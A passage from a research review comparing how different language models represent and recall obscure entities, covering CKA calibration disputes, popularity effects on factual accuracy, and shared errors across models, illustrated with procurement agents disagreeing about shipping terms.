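Researchers also dispute how much of the measured agreement comes from model size. Gröger and colleagues identify two ways that size raises CKA even when representations are unrelated. Wider models produce more numbers per item, which increases chance resemblance. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and because researchers usually report only the best match among all pairs, a high score by chance becomes more likely.

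To correct for this, they shuffle the items in one model, so that each image is paired with a random caption, and compute the score again, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that unrelated representations would exceed only about 5% of the time. A raw score *s* above the threshold then becomes

calibrated score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

and any score below it becomes zero. For example, a small model with a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30 gets a calibrated score of 0.29. A larger model with a raw score of 0.60 but a threshold of 0.50 gets only 0.20, so the order of the two reverses.

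Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. This difference is why they think only neighbourhoods converge.

Shi and colleagues reply that calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold for a best match tends to depend on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best. Calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When they compared models at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested.

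This evidence is also limited, since LLaMA-1 contributed only three model sizes. In the BLOOMZ family, scaling the representations differently reversed the trends for both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the results can depend on the scaling as well as the formula.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a third conclusion, that some of the wider structure converges as well. The researchers connected all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models' trees had in common. Even after calibration, more capable models generally shared more links, although they agreed much less on the exact distances. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so counting shared links is mostly another measure of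 local agreement.

Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia images and found that agreement with vision levelled off among models that did better on reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models on several sets of images. On DOCCI, which has detailed human-written captions, agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was weaker on the Wikipedia images (0.46) and on CC3M, a set with short synthetic captions (0.26).

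The correlation on DOCCI was still 0.66 after calibration. It was 0.59 when Herbst and colleagues shortened the captions to a tenth of their length, so the length of the captions doesn't explain it. They conclude that the trend persists when captions are clean and informative. They found no significant correlation with performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems.

None of these corrections gives rare items more weight. In the example at the start, a threshold of 0.01 would lower the average from 0.575 to 0.571. If the models disagreed completely on the rare items, the corrected average would be 0.566. Calibration makes it easier to tell whether two models agree at all, but it doesn't help identify which items they agree on.

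### Untrained models and problems that models fail

A shuffled comparison shows what unrelated representations would score. An untrained model gives a different baseline, because it has a language model's design but has learned nothing. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with untrained versions. Average CKA was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for the untrained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design and that training makes them less alike.

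Untrained networks can score highly because similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs even when the parameters are random. Klabunde and colleagues warn that similarity scores can reflect the structure of the test items in this way. Usama and Chang's problems came from four tests with different formats, so random networks may have separated the problems by format alone.

Results for this baseline vary across other studies. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, also found much higher CKA without training (about 0.81) than with it (0.01), for one pair of models and a small set of concepts. But neighbour overlap rose with training, from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that a few very large numbers in the trained models' representations distorted CKA. *The Platonic Defense*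 (2026), however, reports that trained encoders scored 30 to 100 times higher than untrained ones on both of its measures. The baseline evidently depends on the models, the items and the measure, so researchers can't reuse one from another study.

An untrained baseline would be especially useful for the word-frequency experiment by Bangachev and colleagues. An untrained model hasn't learned from any text, so extra training on common words can't improve how it represents them. If agreement between untrained models also fell for rarer words, something other than the amount of training on each word would have to explain at least part of the trend.

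Usama and Chang also sorted their problems by difficulty. CKA was higher on hard problems, which at most four of the 14 models solved (0.897), than on easy ones, which at least ten solved (0.830). Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, and so did CKA when they added two models with about 70 billion parameters. Mathematics reversed the pattern, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, and commonsense problems showed almost no difference. Pairs of models also had a higher CKA on problems they answered differently (0.951) than on those they answered alike (0.906).

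Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a problem they can't solve, which makes their representations less distinctive, though the evidence for this is a correlation. Difficulty isn't the same as rarity, but the result shows that models can have similar representations where they perform badly. Two models that have learned little about demurrage might both represent it as some unfamiliar business term. Their agreement score for it would then be high even though they share no useful information about it.

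The size of each group also matters when researchers sort items. Shi and colleagues show that when the pairing of items is random, CKA averages

√(P_A × P_B) / (*n* − 1)

where P_A and P_B are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two models' representations and *n* is the number of items. If both effective dimensions are 15, unrelated representations score about 0.02 on 950 common items and 0.31 on 50 rare ones. Without a correction, models could seem to agree more on the rare items just because there are fewer of them. This can't explain much of the gap that Usama and Chang found, since their groups of hard and easy problems were similar in size.

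### Which items the studies used

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from a few collections of captioned images.

| Study | Test items | How the study divided the results |
|---|---|---|
| Gröger and colleagues | 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions; videos | By model |
| Koepke and colleagues | Up to 15 million web images with captions; ImageNet | By model, gallery size, caption length and image class |
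| Shi and colleagues | The same 1,024 Wikipedia images; up to 16,384 from COCO | By model and gallery size |
| Herbst and colleagues | 1,024 images each from Wikipedia, CC3M, COCO and DOCCI | By model, dataset and caption length |
| Usama and Chang | 800 reasoning problems | By difficulty, subject and layer |
| Bangachev and colleagues | English words | By word frequency |

Only the last of these studies appears to report scores by frequency. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that models and datasets may contain social and cultural biases that an aggregate score can't reveal. An aggregate score also can't reveal differences between common and rare subjects.

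The image collections may differ in how many rare subjects they contain. COCO is short for "Common Objects in Context", while Wikipedia has articles on many small villages, minor politicians and obscure beetles, so rare subjects may make up a large share of the 1,024 Wikipedia items. Herbst and colleagues found overlaps above 0.3 between vision and language models on COCO and DOCCI, compared with a peak of 0.143 for one pair on the Wikipedia images. They suggest that clean, informative captions reveal more of the shared structure, but a larger share of rare subjects could also be one reason for the low Wikipedia scores.

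The new captions from Koepke and colleagues don't separate these explanations. Detailed visual descriptions raised overlap on the Wikipedia images, which seems to support the caption-quality explanation. But a description such as "a small white church beside a road" may also remove a rare concept by replacing the name of a little-known church. A better test would keep the original captions and sort the images by the page views of their source articles.

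ImageNet would allow a similar test because it has the same number of validation images for each class, but its classes include familiar animals, such as the goldfish, and less familiar ones, such as the affenpinscher, a small dog breed. Researchers could count how often each class name appears in a public training dataset and report agreement separately for the most and least common classes.

### What a score would have to report

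Researchers would have to publish a score for each item, as well as the average, for rare items to be visible. Neighbour overlap already provides a score for each item. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) introduces one for measures based on all the pairwise similarities. When it was tested on image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, the classifiers' predictions disagreed most on the images with the lowest scores.

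Scores for individual items are noisy. With ten neighbours, for example, overlap can take only eleven values. Researchers should therefore group items by frequency and report the number of items and the margin of error for each group. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, a group of 50 items gives a margin of about ±0.07, while a margin of ±0.02 requires about 600 items. If a frequency group makes up one item in 10,000, a random sample would need about six million items to include 600 from that group, so researchers would have to select rare items deliberately.

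Local scores may need more items than global ones. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) used up to 30,000 images for a local version of CKA and 10,000 for the ordinary version, because the local scores depended more on the choice of images.

Every frequency group should also use the same gallery, unlike the windows in the word-frequency experiment. A second gallery could test finer distinctions, such as whether two models place "demurrage" the same way among other shipping terms like "detention" and "laytime".

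Finally, each group needs its own baselines. Untrained models would show how much agreement comes from the models' design and the test items. Training the same model twice with different seeds would show how much disagreement arises by chance.

| Frequency group | Items | Models from different developers | Untrained models | Same model, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 600 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
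| Rare | 600 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In this example, rare items produce little agreement between models from different developers or even between two runs of the same model. The shipping firm would gain little by switching to the buyer's model family, because most of the disagreement would come from randomness in training. If the last figure were 0.70 instead, the disagreement would come from differences between the developers' data or designs, and using the same model would probably help.

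## What different models know about obscure entities

Researchers have to compare models' answers, not just their internal representations, to find out whether the buyer's agent and the shipping firm's agent would give the same answer about an obscure port or company. Models generally answer less accurately about obscure entities than about famous ones, but they differ in how they respond when they lack information. Some give little detail, while others keep producing detailed statements that no source supports.

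### Accuracy falls with popularity

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 linked models' factual accuracy to how common or popular the subject was. According to *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025), Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered factual questions better when more training documents covered the subject, and that the link was at least partly causal. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy varied with entity popularity in a set of questions called PopQA, and Sun and colleagues found the same in Head-to-Tail, which divides entities into popular, middling and obscure.

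These studies asked different questions about famous and obscure entities, so the questions about obscure ones may have been harder. In *COMPARISONQA*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed this difference by writing 283,455 multiple-choice questions that each fit two entities of the same type. For example, one question might ask about the founding of either a famous university or a little-known one. They measured an entity's popularity by its number of relationships in DBpedia, a public database built from Wikipedia.

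All 16 models did worse on the less popular entities. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% to 86%, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 80% to 70%. Guessing would give 25%. The gap between more and less popular entities widened when Zong and colleagues also accounted for how confident a model was in the correct statement, growing from 15 points to 21 for Llama 3 8B.

Pairing entities in this way holds the question fixed, but one answer may still be easier to guess than the other. The method would also work well for comparing models. If two models have accuracies a and b, they must both be right on a fraction of at least a + b − 1 of the questions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B were therefore both right on at least 74% of the questions about popular entities and at least 56% of those about less popular ones. How often they agreed on the remaining questions depends on whether they made the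 same mistakes, which accuracy doesn't show.

Toroghi and colleagues let models say they didn't know, whereas multiple-choice questions force them to answer. They took questions about famous people, such as whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met while both were president, and substituted obscure people, such as the politicians Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi. OpenAI's o1 answered 97% of the new yes-or-no questions, almost as many as before, but its accuracy fell from 88% to 67%. Llama 3.3 70B answered only 70% of them and got 50% of the full set right. So o1 got 30% of the questions wrong and Llama 20%, while Llama declined to answer ten times as often.

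Those models are now old, and newer ones encode far more facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts tested, but fail to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answer directly and 11–12% when they reason first. Models still recall less popular facts less reliably, even when they have encoded them.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes two ways a model can fail to state a fact it has learned. Training that penalises wrong answers can teach a model to avoid obscure questions, and common methods of generating text discard unlikely words, which may include the correct name. So two models could both have learned who operates a small port, even if only one names the operator when asked.

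### Three encyclopedias written from memory

A test with fixed questions can't show what a model would bring up on its own. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each write an encyclopedia from memory. Each model started with an article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush and marked links to other subjects. It then wrote articles on those subjects, and so on. Filters merged duplicates and removed generic subjects such as "engineer".

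In a comparison of about 120,000 articles from each of three models, only 20,417 subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias. These shared subjects made up 7.3% of all the subjects covered and about 17% of each encyclopedia. Even 17% is low for models that started from the same place.

Saeed and Razniewski then checked up to ten claims from each sampled article against Wikipedia and classified each claim as supported, contradicted or undetermined. The table compares subjects inside and outside the common core, and covers only those with a Wikipedia article.

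| Model | Claims supported, common core | Claims supported, other subjects | Contradicted share of settled claims, core | Contradicted share of settled claims, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 78.6% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 77.6% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.1% | 64.5% | 4.8% | 5.9% |

The share of supported claims fell by up to 14.6 percentage points outside the core, but contradictions remained rare. In a separate sample of GPT-5 mini's articles, 94% of claims were supported one link away from Bush, compared with 56% six links away, and no more than 2% were contradicted at any distance.

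Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the models remain right about obscure subjects and that Wikipedia covers too little to confirm it. That may be partly true, but a short article about a village is also unlikely to contradict an invented detail about its school. One of their experiments suggests that some of the unconfirmed claims are guesses. When GPT-5 mini began by listing the facts it was fairly confident about, the unconfirmed share of its claims fell from 6.0% to 3.4%. If the unconfirmed claims had all been true facts missing from Wikipedia, it is not obvious why this step would have reduced their share.

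### What the 7.3% measures

The 7.3% figure describes which subjects the models brought up and doesn't show that they disagree about any of them. If only one encyclopedia has an article on a small port, the other two models may know just as much about the port but have never come across a link to it.

Small early differences can also grow. If one model's article on Bush links to a company that another model's article leaves out, the first model may go on to write about the company's founders, factories and competitors. The two models might have written the same articles if both had started with the company.

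The limit on length has a similar effect. When the runs stopped at about 120,000 articles, DeepSeek had already found about 396,000 subjects and Llama about 498,000. Many subjects missing from an encyclopedia had therefore been found but not yet written about.

Saeed and Razniewski reply that such noise can't explain the result. They cite *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025), in which models listed facts about a topic, then listed facts about the things named in those facts. For ancient Babylon, starting from a different subject changed the results no more than repeating the run from the same subject.

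But repeating a run with the same model also changed the results a great deal. Two runs of GPT-4.1 mini, with the same starting point and random sampling turned off, shared on average only 33% of their combined subjects. Different models shared 27%. That average may include pairs of runs of the same model, in which case the figure for different models alone would be about 26%. Either way, most of the difference between two models' lists would also appear between two runs of one model. The 27% covers only the three models whose runs finished, however. The other three kept producing new names, many invented or off topic, until the researchers stopped them.

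Giordano and Razniewski's data also allow a rough comparison with the 7.3%. Each Babylon run found about 1,670 subjects, and three runs of GPT-4.1 mini had between 564 and 689 in common. Together with the average overlap between pairs of runs, this implies that about 20% of all subjects found in three runs appeared in all three. Three different models may therefore differ more than three runs of one model. But the Babylon runs covered a single topic and finished, while the encyclopedias were open to any topic and stopped early, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the models. Running each of the three encyclopedia models several times would settle this.

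The same study provides better evidence about rare entities. Between runs of one model, agreement on Babylonian subjects rose from 22% for those missing from Wikidata to 51% for the most popular quarter of those listed there. GPT-4.1 mini stated the same seven facts about the Celestial Bull, a creature from Mesopotamian myth, in two runs and none in the other eight. A single run can therefore miss facts about an obscure subject that the model is able to state.

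### How three models respond to popularity

Researchers can avoid these problems by giving every model the same list of names. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to state everything they knew about each entity, or to return an empty list if they didn't know it. In one experiment, they tested three models on 200 entities from each of three popularity bands, defined by how many Wikidata statements an entity had.

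The answers were checked against Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages per entity. Precision is the share of a model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that the model states.

| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
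| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had almost the same recall in every popularity band, but their precision changed in opposite directions. GPT-5.4's statements were more reliable for the least popular entities than for the most popular ones, while DeepSeek's were less reliable. A test that measured only recall would miss this difference. For an obscure shipowner, the two models might state about the same number of true facts, but DeepSeek would also make many more claims that the sources don't support. Llama 4 Scout recalled very little at any level of popularity.

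Each percentage is based on 500 sampled statements or facts, so most have a margin of error of about four points, and probably more because many of the samples concern the same entity. The overall changes for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek are probably real, but most of the differences between neighbouring bands could be due to chance. Llama 4 Scout judged all the answers, including its own.

Even the entities in the lowest band aren't very obscure. Each had at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. The village councillor John Smith and most small shipping firms would not have qualified.

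An empty answer is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, because how much a model says also depends on its settings and may depend on its training. In another experiment by Giordano and Razniewski, Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 entities at low reasoning effort but for only 15 at high effort. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people and for at most 16 entities in any other category, perhaps because its developer trained it to be careful about individuals.

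### Rare facts with more than one account

The tests so far count only one answer as correct, but sources often disagree about obscure facts. Suppose one port guide lists five free days before demurrage charges begin and another lists seven. If a buyer's AI agent learned the first figure and a shipping firm's agent learned the second, they would disagree even though neither had made anything up.

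Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested how models handle obscure facts. They started with web documents that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, assuming that models see the facts in them less often. One language model searched for pairs of documents that gave conflicting accounts of a fact, and another wrote questions about the conflicts. The researchers kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources supported both accounts and human reviewers approved it. This left 1,094 questions, which 32 models answered from memory.

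An answer counted as complete if it gave all the accounts, partial if it gave only some of them, and failed if it gave none or included a wrong one.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 45% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B (a small model) | 1% | 24% | 74% |

The best models almost always knew at least one account but left out the other about half the time. Averaged over the models, 39% of answers were complete for people, organisations and events, but only 6% for consumer products and services. The 6% figure is more worrying for procurement agents, because they need to know things like prices and terms of service.

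To study the cause, Pan and colleagues counted the documents in their own collection that supported each account. An increase of one standard deviation in documents supporting the less common account was associated with a rise of 15 percentage points in complete answers. For the more common account, the same increase was associated with a drop of 10 points in failures and a rise of 14 points in partial answers. This suggests that the less common account must appear often enough in training data for models to mention it, although the collection is a stand-in for the data each developer used.

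These facts aren't all rare in the ordinary sense. For example, sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as either 26 or 27 August 1910, and although she is very famous, the second date is obscure. A model might also have learned both dates but give only one because "birth date" in the question is singular. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points, so it had learned at least some of the accounts it left out without reasoning.

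Pan and colleagues also calculated that picking the best answer to each question from all 32 models would raise the complete share to 81% and leave no question without at least one correct account. The models' knowledge evidently differs. But this calculation doesn't show how often two models with partial answers give opposite accounts, which would cause the dispute over free days. On the remaining 206 questions, for example, the models could all have given the same account or been split between the two.

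### Both ignorant, one informed, or both confident

Two models can fail to agree on a correct answer about an obscure entity in three main ways. Both may admit that they don't know, in which case they can look it up. One may know the answer while the other doesn't, in which case the first can explain if the other admits its ignorance. Or both may be confident but give different answers. Neither then has a reason to check, and the conflict may surface only after they have acted on those answers.

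In a preliminary run, Giordano and Razniewski asked three models about an obscure building, the Donald L. Conner House, and got very different responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its architect, address and year of construction. Claude Opus 4.6 made only five statements and left out all three of these facts. GPT-5.4 wrongly named Bruce Goff as the architect and Norman, Oklahoma, as the location. Claude mostly omitted information, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 gave confident answers that contradicted each other.

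Accuracy alone can't show which kind of disagreement is common. The table shows how two invented pairs of models answered questions about 100 obscure terms.

| Outcome | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 40 | 40 |
| One correct, the other admits ignorance (8 each way) | 16 | 16 |
| Both admit ignorance | 40 | 4 |
| Both confident and wrong, with different answers | 4 | 40 |

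All four models are right about 48 terms, but the second pair contradict each other ten times as often as the first.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well 36 models recognise names, and it comes closest to counting the cases where only one model knows about an entity. It counted a name as recognised if the model's answer included at least one specific, true fact that the model couldn't have guessed or taken from the question. Models disagreed most about little-known academics and people known for competition results, and agreed almost completely about well-known methods, conferences and books.

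Disagreement of this kind should be highest for moderately obscure names. If 18 of the 36 models recognise someone, a random pair has a 51% chance of including one model that does and one that doesn't. If only two recognise the person, the chance is 11%, because in most pairs neither model does. Low disagreement about a very obscure person can therefore mean that most models don't recognise them. The recognition score also doesn't separate models that answer "I don't know" from models that give the person a made-up career.

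Researchers can estimate how often that happens by asking models about invented entities. Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", for which the right response is an empty list. GPT-5.4 returned statements for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. These totals don't show which entities each model made statements about, but they limit how many any two models could have in common.

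| Pair | Both silent | Only one makes statements | Both make statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 35–57 | 21–65 | 0–22 |
| GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout | 0–9 | 69–87 | 13–22 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout | 0–9 | 48–66 | 34–43 |

If the buyer's agent ran on GPT-5.4 and the shipping firm's on Llama 4 Scout, then for at least 69 of the 100 names, one agent would give no information while the other described something that doesn't exist. The figures could be lower for real but very obscure entities, since the models might have a little information about them. Both models could also invent the same thing, so matching answers wouldn't prove that either has real information about the subject.

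No published study seems to count all three outcomes separately for the same pairs of models and the same rare entities. Such a study would take little new work, because Giordano and Razniewski have published their models' statements about a shared set of entities, along with verdicts on a sample of those statements. Researchers could sort the entities by popularity, pick a fact such as a building's architect or a company's founding year, and record whether each model gets it right, gets it wrong or leaves it out. They would need several runs per model, because a model might look ignorant of an obscure entity by chance in a single run.

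## Shared errors where models lack knowledge

Two models that both lack a fact often pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests, and they tend to agree even about concepts that don't exist. When models answer in their own words, how often their mistakes match depends heavily on the kind of question. So if the buyer's agent and the shipping firm's agent agree about a rare term, both could still be wrong.

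### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, pairs of models picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Stanford's HELM, which had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM have four.

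Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they had different developers and designs. After accounting for other characteristics, they found that having the same developer raised agreement by only about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Using models from two different developers therefore gives limited protection against shared mistakes.

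Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should compare raw agreement with the agreement each question's options would produce on their own. Suppose that, among models that miss a question, 70% choose one wrong option, 20% choose another and 10% choose a third. Two such models choosing independently would match 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), which is close to the HELM average. The models do agree in such a case, but perhaps only because the question has a convincing wrong option that would also mislead many students.

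Some of the agreement comes from errors in the tests. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a test that both leaderboards use. Every pair of models shared more wrong answers than they would have by choosing at random. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and six of those questions had an incorrect answer key or more than one correct option.

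Flawed questions could also help explain why accurate models seem to make more similar mistakes. Suppose two questions on a 100-question test have incorrect keys, and any two models give the same answer to both of these and to a third of the other questions they both miss. Two weak models that miss 20 of the same questions would agree on 8 of them, or 40%, while two strong models that miss only 5 of the same questions would agree on 3, or 60%. Bradley considers such flaws exceptional, so they probably explain only part of the pattern.

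Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, corrected for another source of agreement, models' preference for certain answer positions. GPT-4.1, for example, chose option D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. On graduate-level science questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong, the two picked the same option 50–71% of the time, depending on the Claude model. Position preferences alone would have produced 27–38% agreement. These figures cover only 12 to 15 questions per pair, and the result for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

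*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested knowledge closer to what a contract agent needs. It gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The study gives no chance level for this figure, which could be high partly because few models missed some questions. If only one model misses a question, its answer is automatically the most common wrong one.

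### Agreement on invented concepts

An invented concept is the extreme case of a rare one, since no model has read anything about it. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects and to mark one of four options as correct. All the models then answered the questions in new sessions, with the options shuffled. In one question, the models had to choose which celestial event signals the return of a sage in the texts of the "Zorban faith".

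No option could be true, but the answering models chose the intended one 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In a second version, the model writing the question first wrote a paragraph explaining the concept. The answering models never saw this paragraph, but they chose the intended option 86% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues looked for clues that might reveal the answer. In the second version, the intended option was often the longest, and its text tended to be the most predictable to a model. Neither clue was enough to explain the scores, and three AI researchers who tried to guess the answers did much worse than the models. Older models did little better than chance, even one with 20 billion parameters, while Mistral 7B did well even before its developer trained it to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect that the agreement comes from the text used in pretraining,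 the first and largest stage of training, though they couldn't check this without access to that text.

The models probably share a sense of what a correct test answer looks like, rather than a belief about the Zorban faith. Without options to choose from, two models might describe quite different religions. They might also decline to answer, as GPT-5.4 usually did when Giordano and Razniewski asked it about invented entities.

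### Famous names in place of obscure ones

Two models that lack a fact may also agree because both fall back on a famous name. Suppose someone asks two models who owned a little-known Greek cargo ship in 1962. The right answer is Petros Vallis, a shipowner made up for this example, who appears on only a few web pages. Both models have learned that the owner was probably a Greek shipping magnate, and both were trained on a great deal of text about Aristotle Onassis. The table shows invented probabilities for their answers.

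| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle Onassis | 50% | 40% |
| Stavros Niarchos | 20% | 30% |
| Petros Vallis (correct) | 10% | 1% |
| Other names, different for each model | 20% | 29% |

If each model gives its most likely answer, both name Onassis, even though model A has learned more about Vallis than model B has. If they instead sample answers from these probabilities, they agree only about 26% of the time. How a developer sets up two agents can therefore change how often they agree, even if their knowledge stays the same.

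*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives some evidence that the right name often ranks low among a model's candidate answers. It examined questions that models answered wrongly but with high confidence. On a set of questions about obscure entities, the first word or word fragment of the right answer typically ranked 42nd among Mistral-7B's candidates, and in about a third of cases it wasn't in the top 100. On a set about better-known facts, fewer than 8.3% of right answers ranked below 100th.

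In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied the names that models give when they answer incorrectly. They asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born, and measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. When ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) was wrong, it named something more popular than the right answer about 40% to 70% of the time. Models also tended to be more confident in a wrong answer if it was popular or often appeared alongside the subject of the question.

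If a model picked its wrong answers from the same pool as the right ones, without regard to fame, about half would be more popular than the right answer. Only the upper end of the 40–70% range therefore suggests a strong bias towards famous names. Results differ greatly between the three kinds of question.

| ChatGPT's wrong answers | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
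| Median popularity of the right answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of the answer given | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Distinct names as a share of wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |

When ChatGPT got a birthplace wrong, it usually named a well-known city, and each city it named appeared in about 7.5 wrong answers on average. When it got a film's director wrong, it mostly gave a different name each time, typically someone more obscure than the real director. This suggests that two models guessing birthplaces will probably name the same city fairly often, while two guessing directors should seldom match, but Ni and colleagues did not compare the wrong answers of different models.

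Their results are also only correlations. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested cause and effect by changing only the wrong options for each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 67% of the questions correctly when every wrong option was less popular than the right one, and 59% when every wrong option was more popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. But four smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, did no worse when the wrong options were more popular, perhaps because a famous name that has nothing to do with the question is easy to rule out.

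In another version of the test, "none of the above" was correct, and the other options were one famous name and two obscure ones. The 22 open models in the main experiment chose the famous name 34% of the time and "none of the above" only 11%. The remaining 55% went to the two obscure names, or about 27% each. The models usually chose a wrong name, but they chose the famous one only slightly more often than each obscure one.

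### Other shared defaults

Two models that have learned nothing about an item can still give the same answers about it if both have learned what is typical of its category. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, many of them obscure. All four models were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions. If their errors were independent and all the questions equally hard, each model would have to be wrong 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors, which is about as often as random guessing would be.

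In 75 of the 172 cases, the models wrongly answered that people had used a script for religion, which is a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar old script. Two agents might similarly both answer that a small port allows five free days before demurrage begins, because five is a common figure elsewhere. However, yes-or-no questions exaggerate this kind of agreement, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

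### When models answer in their own words

Open questions leave much more room for different mistakes. Some of the best evidence comes from programming, where models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, who collected 576,000 responses from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. The models invented 205,474 different package names, and 81% of those names appeared in only one model's responses. The 81% figure counts each name once, however often it appeared, so shared names could account for more than 19% of all invented recommendations.

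*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that about 55% of the modules that models invented came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented names. A module is a section of a crate, which is a package of code in the programming language Rust. The study suggests that gaps in the training data lead different models to confuse the same modules, while the other errors depend more on context.

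Numerical estimates show a different kind of shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of various quantities. Average errors on each question correlated at 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 with methods that limit the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation. But models can err in the same direction without giving the same answer. If the true value is 100, estimates of 1,000 and 5,000 are both too high, yet agents that relied on them would still disagree.

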